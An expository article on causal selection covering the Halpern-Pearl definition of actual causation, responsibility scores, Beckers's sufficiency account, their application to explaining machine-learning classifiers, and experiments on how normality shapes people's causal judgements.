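# How people and algorithms select the causes of an outcome among its inputs

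## What it means to ask which input caused an outcome

Causal selection means singling out one or a few of the factors that contributed to an outcome as its cause. In the standard example, lightning strikes a dead tree and the forest burns. The fire also needed dry wood and oxygen, but people name the lightning as the cause. Philosophers have puzzled over this since at least John Stuart Mill in 1843, and psychologists now measure it in experiments. Computer scientists face a version of the problem with machine-learning models. A model computes its output from many input values at once, and software that explains the output to a person has to select the few that mattered.

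Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, imagine a rational agent who knows everything about how a forest fire started but has no view on whether the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. The agent isn't missing any facts about the fire, so people who name the lightning as the cause are adding something to those facts, and what they add needs its own explanation.

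### Three questions behind one word

"What causes fires?" is a question about general tendencies. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection*, holds that judgements of selection are only one of many kinds of causal judgement, and claims about tendencies are another. A poison that kills most people who swallow it has that tendency whether people swallow it often or hardly ever.

Something that tends to cause an outcome may play no part in a particular case. Suppose Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The poison was deadly, but it did not contribute to this death. The *actual causes* of an outcome are the particular events, or input values, that brought it about. In the forest fire, the lightning, the dry wood and the oxygen are all actual causes, but the colour of the trees and the day of the week are not.

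Causal selection is how people choose which of several contributing factors to call the cause of an outcome. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, also treats finding an event's causes as a separate mental process from choosing a few of them as the explanation.

Morris and colleagues, whom Woodward quotes, don't accept the separation. They prefer a single process that gives every factor a graded rating, such as zero for the colour of a camper's shirt, a low rating for the oxygen and a high one for the match. On that view, being a cause just means having a rating above zero. Woodward's best evidence against it comes from cases where two events could each produce the effect and one does so first, as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. In experiments with simulated collisions of this kind,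 unpublished when he wrote, people gave the event that got there first the top rating and the other zero, regardless of how often each kind of event usually happened. In cases like the fire, by contrast, the favoured factor is rated higher than the others, but typically no factor is rated at the top or bottom of the scale, and how often each factor occurs does affect the ratings.

That is suggestive rather than decisive. A direct test would be to ask people whether the factor they passed over *also* caused the fire, but Woodward knows of no published experiment that does so. He replaces the oxygen in his own example with dry leaves because, in work he cites by Cheng and Novick (1991), people did not count a factor as a cause at all if it was always present. Quillien and Lucas separate the two steps only to analyse the task, and do not claim that the mind performs them one after the other.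 The analytic distinction is enough for our purposes. A formal definition of actual cause returns a yes or a no, while people's ratings come in degrees, and any comparison must allow for the possibility that they are answers to different questions.

Some philosophers have long doubted that causal selection is worth studying. David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination", and many philosophers followed him in treating the choice of "the" cause as a fact about the speaker's interests. Woodward thinks this was at least an exaggeration, since the choices follow regular patterns and often seem to serve a purpose. It is still unclear what that purpose is, but one proposal is that people pick out the factor it would make most sense to act on. When two cars collide at a crossing, the collision depends on both drivers being there and on somebody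 having invented the car, but it makes most sense to act on the driver who ran the red light. Quillien and Lucas lean towards a related idea, that people look for causes that would have led to the same effect even if the details had been somewhat different. Oxygen does not meet that standard well as the cause of a fire, because it is usually present without one.

### Causal models, interventions and the but-for test

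To compare answers one needs a way of writing the situation down. A *causal model* is a set of variables together with equations that fix how each depends on the others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build one for a fire with two possible sources, lightning and a match that an arsonist drops. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. If either source would be enough, the equation is

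fire = max(lightning, match),

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is

fire = min(lightning, match).

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side sets the value of the left, but not the reverse, so a fire that starts in some third way does not make lightning strike.

The modeller has already chosen which variables to include. Unattended campfires have no variable, so no analysis of this model can find that a campfire was to blame. Oxygen has none either, since it is part of the background that makes the equation true, but it would become a candidate if the modeller gave it a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock hold, though, that once the variables are chosen, there is a fact of the matter about which equations are right, because the equations describe what would happen if something changed the variables.

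Such a change is an *intervention*. It sets a variable to a value directly, overriding the variable's usual causes, and leaves the other equations as they are. It need not be carried out by a person. If an intervention sets the match to 0, there is no fire in the wet forest, but lightning still burns down the dry one. Setting the match to 0 this way implies nothing about what the arsonist was thinking.

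Interventions make the oldest test for causes easy to state. The *but-for test* counts an input as a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome, as in "but for the match, there would have been no fire." Hume wrote down a version of it in 1748, and it may be the test that courts use most to decide whether an act caused an injury. In the wet forest, the lightning and the match both pass, correctly, but the test gives no basis for choosing between them. In the dry forest, when lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops the match, either one would start the fire without the other, so neither passes and the test identifies no cause. The Halpern-Pearl definition, the best-known repair, applies the test with some of the other variables held at chosen values.

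### Two senses of "normal"

If the lightning and the dry leaves both pass the but-for test, we need another criterion to choose between them. The usual one is *normality*, which has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the statistical sense, an event is normal if it usually happens. Dry leaves are common in a summer forest and lightning strikes are rare, so the lightning is abnormal.

In the prescriptive sense, an event is normal if it is what ought to happen. Woodward gives an example from the psychological literature in which a secretary keeps pens on the desk. Administrative staff are allowed to take them, but professors are not. One day a professor and a staff member each take a pen, leaving none, and the secretary cannot write down an important message. The professor's act would break the rule even if professors took pens every day. With or without the rule, a pen would have been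 left if either person had not taken one, so the but-for test treats the two alike.

Halpern and Hitchcock include moral rules, laws, company policies and standards of proper functioning, such as how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work, in the prescriptive sense of normality. They also think that people shift from one sense to the other without noticing. They give the example of teachers who used to force left-handed schoolchildren to write with the right hand, as if most people doing so were a reason why everyone should. In experiments, both kinds of normality affect which cause people name.

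In some cases, only a norm seems to determine which input people call the cause. A gardener fails to water the plants in his care, and they die. The plants would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so her failure to water them passes the but-for test, as his does. Yet people say the gardener's failure killed the plants and don't think to mention the Queen.

### A classifier is a causal model too

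A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as pictures into "cat" and "dog". Once trained, it is a very simple causal model. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats each pixel as a variable and the label as the outcome, with the network itself as the single equation that determines the label from the pixels. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses the same two-layer structure for models that predict whether a logical formula is true.

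To intervene on such a model, someone changes one input, leaves the rest alone, and runs the program again to see the output, which nobody can do with a real forest. This assumes that the inputs don't influence one another, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues warn that this may be only an approximation for data in tables. For example, a person's income and savings are in separate columns, but one affects the other.

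Two kinds of explanation for a model's output are common in this literature. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) describes a loan applicant, Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000 a year, and has savings of 20,000 and debts of 200,000. The bank's model turns her down. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a changed input, usually close to the real one, for which the model would have produced a different output. For example, the model would have approved Sara's loan if her income or her savings had been 4,000 higher. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share in the output. With invented figures, it might give −0.30 to her income, −0.15 to her savings and 0 to the suburb she lives in. SHAP and LIME are two popular feature attribution methods.

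The attribution produces a ranking and so at least looks like an answer to the selection question. Sara's list of changes does not rank anything. It shows that her income and her savings each made a difference, and Baron cites a review by Verma and colleagues with exactly this complaint, that counterfactual explanations do not tell people which feature was the principal reason for the decision. (Baron's own vocabulary can mislead here. He uses "the cause" for the complete set of things that led to an output, whereas in ordinary speech, and in work on causal selection, "the cause" is the one that somebody has picked out.)

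What causes a model's prediction may not cause anything outside the computer. A model learns correlations from its training data, and *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) stresses that these are not guaranteed to match how the world works. In one of its examples, a hiring model rejects a CV that it would have accepted had the CV included Python and AI. Adding the two terms changes the prediction but not the applicant's skills. The first counterfactual explanations were similar. They listed the words on a website without which a model would not have labelled the site as adult content, but deleting those words would not have removed the pictures. Sara can reasonably ask both why the model refused her and what makes people fail to repay loans, but an explanation of the model's output answers only the first question.

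### The three-box game

Fires and loans bring too much with them for a fair comparison of methods. People have views about arsonists, and nobody knows the equation inside the bank's model. Quillien and Lucas devised a game that avoids both difficulties. A player draws one ball from each of three boxes. Every box holds 20 balls, some coloured and the rest black, and the player wins with at least two coloured balls. As a causal model it has three inputs, each 1 for a coloured ball and 0 for a black one, and one equation:

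win = 1 if low + middle + high ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

The boxes differ only in how many coloured balls they hold. "Low", "middle" and "high" refer to the chance of drawing a coloured ball. The experiment used two winning rounds.

| Box | Coloured balls out of 20 | Chance of a coloured ball | Draw in the three-ball win | Draw in the two-ball win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.05 | coloured | coloured |
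| Middle | 10 | 0.5 | coloured | coloured |
| High | 19 | 0.95 | coloured | black |

With these chances a player wins exactly half of all rounds. Both rounds in the table are unusual ways to win. The three-ball win has a probability of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.02375, or about one round in 42. The two-ball win has a probability of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00125, or one round in 800. No one breaks a rule in either round, so only the statistical sense of normality applies. The game is a function from three inputs to a yes or a no, so one can run an explanation algorithm on it as if it were a trained classifier.

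Participants in the study first played ten rounds to become familiar with the boxes. Each then saw one of the two winning rounds, played by somebody else, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that the player won *because* he drew a coloured ball from a given box. Before going on, the reader may want to decide which draw caused the three-ball win, which caused the two-ball win, and, if the answers differ, why.

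The answer depends on which alternatives one compares with the actual round, such as replacing one ball and keeping the other two, or drawing all three again. It also depends on how one turns those comparisons into a score for each draw. Every account of causal selection, for people or for machines, has to specify both the alternatives and the scoring method.

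## Testing whether an input is a cause at all: the Halpern-Pearl definition

The but-for test fails whenever something else would have brought about the same outcome. In *overdetermination*, two events both bring about the outcome and either would have been enough alone, like the lightning and the match in the dry forest. In *preemption*, one event brings about the outcome and stops another from doing so, as Sharon's shot stopped Paula's poison from killing Victoria. Victoria would have died from the poison without the shot, and from the shot without the poison, so neither event passes the test.

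People judge the two cases differently. The lightning and the match both seem to have contributed to the fire, but the poison did not contribute to Victoria's death. Quillien and Lucas suspect that people don't even consider a preempted event as a candidate when they choose among causes. A better test has to count both the lightning and the match as causes and exclude the poison.

The simplest repair is to consider changing several events at once. A set of events then counts as the cause if changing all of them changes the outcome and changing only some of them does not. This works for the fire, but in Victoria's case it makes the shooting and the poisoning equally joint causes of the death, even though the poison never took effect. The Halpern-Pearl definition also considers such facts about what happened between the events and the outcome.

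### The definition in symbols and in words

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published their first version in 2001. There have been three, and the latest is also the simplest. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states it for a causal model M in a context u, where the context is whatever outside the model settles the values of its inputs. Let φ be the outcome and X = x the candidate cause, which can be one variable with its actual value or several. The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x′, and (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in that model and context. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

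- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there are a set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, and alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is the but-for test with one addition. While changing the candidate, we may hold any set W of other variables at their actual values. The alternative situation in which the outcome doesn't happen is called the *witness*. Since W can be empty, anything that passes the ordinary but-for test also passes AC2. AC3 requires that the cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

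In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize the idea by saying that A is a cause of B if there is some true fact C such that, given C, B would not have happened without A.

Suzy and Billy's rocks show how this works. The model needs a variable for each throw, one for each hit, and one for the bottle:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

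bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If we remove Suzy's throw and let everything else follow, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. But the definition lets us hold variables at their actual values, and Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold "Billy hits" at no and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the same test would require holding "Suzy hits" at no, and her rock did hit.

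Halpern and Pass admit that holding some facts fixed while changing others seems ad hoc at first, but they defend it by pointing to its other uses. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through both salary and the lender's impression of how reliable men and women are. Someone who thinks it legitimate to consider salary, but not the impression, will want to separate the two effects. Holding the impression at its actual value while changing gender isolates the effect through salary.

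In the dry forest, there is no useful fact to hold fixed. The lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match, and holding either fixed keeps the fire burning. Only changing both prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair, and the lightning and the match are each *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that the things people call causes in ordinary language often correspond to these parts. Denying that the lightning was a cause sounds odd, but the definition does distinguish this case from the wet forest, where the fire needed both and each is a cause by itself.

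### What was wrong with the earlier versions

The 2001 version of AC2 allowed more freedom, because the variables in W could be set to values they did not actually have. In the dry forest, if we set the match to 0, the fire depends on the lightning, which makes the lightning a cause by itself. But the same freedom would also make Billy's throw a cause, because it would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a second part to AC2, which requires the outcome to still occur when the candidate has its actual value and W has its new values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement, because if we remove Suzy's throw and return "Billy hits" to no, the bottle does not shatter even though Billy throws.

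Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

death = (A loads and B shoots) or C shoots.

A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies. Intuitively, A's loading of B's gun did not cause the death. The 2001 version of the definition counts it as a cause, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun. Halpern and Pearl's journal paper, *Causes and Explanations* (2005), fixed this by requiring that the outcome still occur when only some of the imagined changes are made. If we change only C's action, so that neither B nor C shoots, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's act no longer counts as a cause.

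*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that the 2005 revision sometimes makes a combination of events a cause when no smaller part of it is one, although Halpern and Pearl had claimed that a cause would always be a single event. There were also more counterexamples to the 2005 version. In one, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because it would have made a difference if the coffee had been poisoned.

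The definition gave stranger results for elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. A's 17 voters are causes of A's victory and B's 2 are not, as one would hope. Now suppose a third candidate, C, is also on the ballot but gets no votes. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, the count would have been 9 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. If one of B's supporters had then switched to C as well, A and C would have tied. The definition therefore counts B's supporters as causes of A's victory, merely because C was on the ballot.

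The 2015 version blocks all of these by requiring the variables in W to keep their actual values. There was no poison, B did not shoot, and nobody voted for C, so none of the witnesses is allowed. The bodyguard's antidote is still part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of heart, but Halpern finds this tolerable. He also proves that anything that is part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in both earlier ones, so the change can only remove candidates.

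The definition still accepts some causes that it should reject. In another version of the story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison were still there without the antidote, the victim would die. All three versions of the definition therefore make the antidote a cause of the survival, though the bodyguard only cancelled a danger he had caused himself. Halpern deals with this case by ruling out witnesses that are too abnormal. He doesn't claim to have found the right definition, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

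### A bank that checks only men

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, apply the 2015 version to an invented lender, the Old Boys' Club Bank. The bank runs a credit check on men and turns everybody else away:

check = gender is male

failed check = check and credit is bad

loan = gender is male and not failed check

Bob, a man with bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank rejects him. With good credit he would have passed the check and received the loan, so his credit is a but-for cause. His gender isn't a cause, because the bank would also have rejected him if he had been a woman. Holding any of the facts about his application fixed doesn't change this, since under the last equation only men receive loans.

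Alice is a woman with bad credit, and the bank also turns her down. Under the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit is a cause. If only her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman, and if she had been a man with bad credit, she would have failed the credit check. Changing both would have got her the loan, so the simple repair, which looks for sets of changes, makes her gender and her credit joint causes, even though the bank never looked at her credit. The table shows each change in turn.

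| Change to Alice | Fact held fixed | Credit check? | Failed check? | Loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit becomes good | none | no | no | no |
| Gender becomes male | none | yes | yes | no |
| Credit becomes good | she did not fail a check | no | no | no |
| Gender becomes male | she did not fail a check | yes | no | yes |

The last row is the witness. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender to male, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause of the denial. Her credit is not a cause, because changing it would not get her the loan, whichever facts we hold fixed. Gender and credit together fail AC3, which requires a cause to be minimal, because gender alone is enough.

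This witness may seem odd because it describes a man with bad credit who takes the check and does not fail it. Holding "check" at no works just as well and describes a more believable case, in which the bank forgot to check him. Urbaniak and colleagues also support the verdict without counterfactuals. Tracing the equations with Alice's values shows that her credit enters only through "failed check", which is false, so it contributes nothing to the decision.

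### Responsibility, and the three-box game

Chockler and Halpern attached a number to the definition's yes or no in an earlier paper, *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). The *responsibility* of an input for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to move off their actual values before the outcome depends on that input. An input that plays no part in any cause gets 0. A but-for cause has k = 0 and so a responsibility of 1. Alice's gender gets 1 too, because holding a variable where it already is does not count as moving it. In the 17–2 election with two candidates, seven of A's supporters would have to switch to B before the next one's vote decided the result, so each of the 17 has a responsibility of 1/8.

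In the three-box game, a player who draws three coloured balls still wins if any one of them is turned black, but loses if any two are. So there are three causes, each a pair of draws: low and middle, low and high, and middle and high. Changing one draw affects the outcome only if another changes too, so each draw has a responsibility of 1/2. If the player wins with only the low and middle balls coloured, turning either one black loses the game, so each is a cause by itself, with a responsibility of 1. The black ball from the high box has a responsibility of 0, because a coloured ball in its place could only have helped the player.

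| Draw | Coloured balls in the box, out of 20 | Responsibility, three-ball win | Responsibility, two-ball win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Middle | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| High | 19 | 1/2 | 0 (black ball) |

The calculation doesn't use the second column. The responsibilities would be the same whether the low box held only coloured balls or just one. The score does differ between the two rounds, since the low draw counts for twice as much when there was no ball to spare. But within a round, all the draws that contributed get the same score, so if people rank them, they must be using something that the definition leaves out.

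The definition picks out pairs of draws as causes rather than single draws, but this need not count against it. According to *Plural Causes*, a study of causal selection, people can pick out several events together as the main cause. The problem is that the definition counts all three pairs as causes and gives no reason to prefer one.

Urbaniak and colleagues give another example of the same limitation. Someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump, and the petrol station burns. Someone else drops one two hundred feet away, where it grazes the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station with its tail alight. Each dropped match has a witness that makes it a cause of the fire, so a yes-or-no definition treats them alike, although most people would surely hold the second person less responsible.

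Psychologists call the same formula for responsibility *pivotality*. Lagnado, Zultan and colleagues tested it with team games in which participants weren't told the odds, and Quillien and Lucas revisit the data in the *Supplementary Information* for their paper. In one game, a team wins if A succeeds, B succeeds, and at least one of C and D does. If A, C and D all fail, C or D would have to succeed before A's failure mattered, so A's responsibility is 1/2. If the team would have won had A succeeded, A's responsibility is 1, and participants did hold A more responsible in that case.

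In another game, the team needs C, D, and at least one of A and B. All four fail. Each player has a score of 1/3, because two others would have to succeed before that player's own result could change the outcome. Participants nevertheless blamed C and D more than A and B. Their judgements therefore seem to depend partly on how much the team needed each player before the round began, which a count of changes from the actual round does not capture. The participants were rating blame or responsibility, though, and might have answered differently if asked about causes.

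### What is left of the definition for a classifier

The definition got Alice's case right because the model had a variable between her gender and the decision that one could hold fixed. The usual two-layer model of a classifier has no intermediate variables. It also treats the inputs as *causally independent*, which Chockler and Halpern define to mean that setting any input does not change the values of the others.

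Under these assumptions, AC2's allowance for holding other variables at their actual values makes no difference. When we change one input, the others keep their actual values anyway, and the only other variable we could hold fixed is the output itself. The definition therefore reduces to the but-for test on sets. A cause of the output is a set of feature changes that alters it, when no smaller part of that set would. This is the same simple repair that gave the poison the same status as the gunshot.

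Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the example of a classifier that takes four features, each 0 or 1, and labels the input (1, 0, 0, 1) as 0. Changing only the first feature changes the label, so its responsibility is 1. Changing only the second feature leaves the label at 0, as does changing only the third and fourth, but changing all three produces the label 1. If the second feature affects the label only when at least two others are also changed, its responsibility is 1/3. This calculation needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it can be used even when nobody can interpret the network that computes them.

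Treating the Old Boys' Club Bank as a black box hides how it reaches its decisions. Its inputs and outputs show only that it lends to men with good credit and nobody else. Alice would have to change both her gender and her credit to get a loan, so the two form a joint cause and each gets 1/2. Suppose a second bank first rejects everyone with bad credit, then rejects the remaining women. It makes the same decision as the first bank about every possible applicant, but it rejected Alice for her credit without checking her gender. Given each bank's equations, the full definition returns opposite verdicts for the two banks. A method that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, however many queries it makes.

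*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a firm that hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy objects to everyone who is religious and Cindy to everyone who isn't, so the firm rejects everybody. Suppose a religious candidate applies. If we hold fixed that Cindy did not object and change the candidate's religion, Billy doesn't object either, and the firm hires the candidate. The candidate's religion was therefore a cause of the rejection, on both Beckers's definition and Halpern's, even though changing it alone would not have changed the decision. An auditor who sent in pairs of applications that differed only in religion would find nothing wrong, because the firm would reject both.

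In both examples the model leaves out steps inside the decision procedure. A model can also leave out causal relations among the features themselves. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that the pixels of an image have no such relations. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because they depict the same objects, but covering part of a photograph with a coloured patch does not change the rest. They expect that the assumption may fail for concept bottleneck models, which first identify human-readable concepts in the input and then compute the label from those. Their argument does not address whether the network has internal steps like the bank's credit check, and a model with a single equation can't show whether it does.

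For data about people, the assumption is usually false, and Beckers shows with a loan example how much can depend on it. A bank approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000,

and an applicant's savings are 0.3 × income plus an initial deposit. One applicant earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000, which gives 200,000, so the bank refuses. If income and savings were independent, the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income also brings higher savings. With the same initial deposit of 2,500, an income of 85,000 goes with savings of 28,000, and the total comes to exactly 225,000, so anything slightly above 85,000 will do.

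The right figure to give the applicant depends on the question. If the question is how the program responds to an altered application form, the answer is 100,000, because one can edit one box on the form and leave the other alone. If the applicant wants to know what would have happened with a better-paid job, the bank needs a model of how savings depend on income. It must then choose whether to hold savings fixed or let them change with income. Beckers proves that this choice does not affect the result when the inputs are independent. He advises stating the choice along with the explanation, because an applicant who hears only "85,000" may get the better job, spend the savings, and find that the bank refuses again.

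### The verdict depends on the variables

The modeller's choice of variables determines which events can be tested as causes, and it can also change the result of the test. If the model of the rock-throwing story leaves out the two "hits" variables, it has the same equation as the model of the dry forest, and Suzy and Billy are joint causes.

Adding variables can also change which inputs count as causes. Halpern extends the dry-forest model with three variables for whether the fire came about by lightning only, by the match only, or by both, which is what actually happened. If the lightning is removed and "match only" is held at its actual value of no, there is no fire. So the lightning is now a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the match. If "match only" is the only variable added, and the fire depends on it and the lightning, then the lightning is a cause and the match isn't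 part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, because someone who includes a variable for how the fire came about presumably cares about that, and the verdict ought to reflect it.

The three-box game gives some reason to doubt this defence. Suppose the house records two-ball wins and three-ball wins separately, and we add a variable for each, so that a player wins if either is true. In the three-ball round, if we turn the low ball black and hold "two-ball win" at its actual value of no, the player does not win. The low draw is now a cause by itself, and its responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1, as does that of each of the other two draws. That may be acceptable, but the new variables also make drawing a *black* ball a cause of winning in the two-ball round. If we turn the black ball from the high box into a coloured one and hold "three-ball win" at no, the player does not win.

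Nobody would accept that verdict. But it is hard to see how one could reject it because its witness breaks the rules of the game, and still keep the welcome verdicts. Its witness has three coloured balls and no win. The witness that promoted the low draw also breaks the rules, since it has two coloured balls and no win. The witness in Halpern's fire has the same problem, because in it the match alone fails to burn a dry forest. In the rock-throwing case the witness could at least happen, because Billy might throw and miss.

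### Beckers's alternative: what was enough

Beckers looks for what was enough to guarantee the outcome, whereas Halpern and Pearl look for what would have changed it. Sufficiency was already used in law, in Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern showed in 2008 that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

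In Beckers's account, a *sufficient explanation* consists of some variables with their values and a network of other variables. If nobody intervenes on the network, those values guarantee the outcome, whatever happens to everything else. The explanation is good if it fits what actually happened and no other such explanation uses fewer values or a smaller network. X = x *rather than* x′ is an actual cause if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation and replacing x with x′ would not give a sufficient explanation that is at least as simple.

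The clause about replacement applies when, for example, a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the sprinklers put it out, and the building does not burn down. The fire guaranteed that outcome provided that the sprinklers worked, but having no fire would have guaranteed it even without them, so the fire did not cause the building's survival. Bob's gender is not a cause for the same reason. A man with bad credit is sure to be refused a loan as long as the credit check works, but a woman is sure to be refused even if it doesn't. Alice's gender is a cause, because it was enough for the refusal and being a man would not have been.

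The two definitions differ on the dry forest. The lightning and the match were each enough for the fire, so Beckers counts each as a cause in its own right, which is closer to how people talk. When the inputs are independent and one equation determines the output, the definitions differ only in how they group the inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient for the output exactly when no change to the remaining inputs can alter the output. Any change that does alter the output must therefore involve at least one input from every sufficient set, so both definitions pick out the same inputs overall. In the three-ball win, the smallest sufficient sets are again the three pairs of draws. In the two-ball win, the only one is the low and middle draws together. Beckers's definition does not rank the draws either.

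His definition is more useful for someone who has got what they wanted and would like to keep it. Suppose an applicant to the lender in his loan example earns 250,000 and made an initial deposit of 50,000, and so has savings of 125,000. The loan would have gone through even with no income, since five times the deposit is already 250,000, so on Halpern's definition the income was not a cause by itself. But an income of 250,000 secures the loan whatever happens to the savings, and an income of 200,000 would not. This is useful to an applicant who is thinking of spending the savings and moving to a job that pays less.

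Halpern's definition is more useful to someone the bank has refused, because each of its witnesses describes a change that would have reversed the decision and the facts that would have had to stay the same. A cause under Beckers's definition need not come with such a change. Beckers also assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic model of the applicant's finances, and he acknowledges that fully specified causal models are notoriously hard to obtain.

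## Settling what counts as normal: experiments on people's causal judgements

People rank the inputs that contributed to an outcome, which neither Halpern's definition nor Beckers's does, and researchers usually explain the ranking by how normal each input is. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read a short story and rate how far they agree that someone or something in it caused the outcome. Experimenters can change a sentence or two of the story to make an event rare or common, forbidden or allowed, without changing the causal model.

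### The professor's pen

In the story of the secretary's pens, the professor breaks a rule but does nothing unusual. Knobe and Fraser introduced the story in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), writing that professors usually take the pens, as the assistants do, despite repeated emails reminding them that only assistants may. The 18 undergraduates who were given the story agreed, on average, that Professor Smith had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had. Eighteen students are weak evidence, but Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, list fifteen later studies that confirm the effect and call it one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

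Smith and the assistant differ in rank as well as in what the rule allows them to do. In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (2015), Phillips, Luguri and Knobe therefore used a second version in which professors and assistants are both allowed to take pens and usually do. Readers of this version were significantly less inclined to say that Smith caused the problem, although he did the same thing with the same result, and professors took pens just as commonly in both versions.

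In another study, by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, readers used their own moral norms to judge stories about abortion and euthanasia. People with opposing moral views gave opposing answers about what the person who carried out the act had caused.

These are cases of *abnormal inflation*, in which people judge an unusual or forbidden event to be more of a cause when the outcome needed several events. The lightning in the forest fire is a statistical case, since lightning is unusual rather than forbidden.

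### One person's offence and another person's rating

In the American case *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could get at it. The child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) noted that this reasoning is odd. The seller's conduct would have been the same if the family had been careful, yet their negligence changed whether he counted as having caused the injury.

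They tested the idea with much smaller stakes. Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends from an antique shop, and Bill either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. Sixty people rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Sue had caused the two of them to own a matching pair, and how far they agreed that Bill had. Bill's average rating was 4.80 when he paid and 5.97 when he stole, another case of abnormal inflation. Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37, though she had done nothing different. This second effect, called *supersession*, occurs when people judge one event to be less of a cause because another event that the outcome also needed is abnormal.

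Kominsky and colleagues tested whether people treat causation as a fixed supply, so that seeing one person as more of a cause means seeing another as less of one. Participants read about a motion detector that goes off when it detects more than one person in a room. Suzy is supposed to arrive at nine. Billy is either supposed to arrive then too or has been told to stay away, and both turn up. Suzy's causal rating was 4.11 when Billy was supposed to be there and 2.46 when he was not. Other participants read that the detector goes off for a single person, and Suzy's ratings were then practically the same, at 4.62 and 4.53. If causation were a fixed supply, Billy's disobedience should have lowered Suzy's rating in both versions.

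The last experiment in the series involved no wrongdoing. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and needs both heads and a high enough total to win. The total must be higher than 2 in one version (a 35 in 36 chance) and higher than 11 in the other (a 1 in 36 chance). In both versions the coin comes up heads and Alex rolls a 12. People rated their agreement that he won *because of the coin flip* at 5.19 when the dice were almost sure to succeed and 2.88 when they were almost sure to fail. When either the coin or the dice would have been enough to win, the ratings were 4.27 and 4.46, and the difference was not significant.

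### When the offender becomes less of a cause

Participants in the motion-detector study did not rate Billy. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) used the same story and three new ones to ask about the person whose behaviour varied. Their formula for causal strength, the necessity-sufficiency model, implied that when either of two events would have been enough to cause the outcome, breaking a rule should make someone *less* of a cause. They called this *abnormal deflation*, and as far as they knew, nobody had predicted it before.

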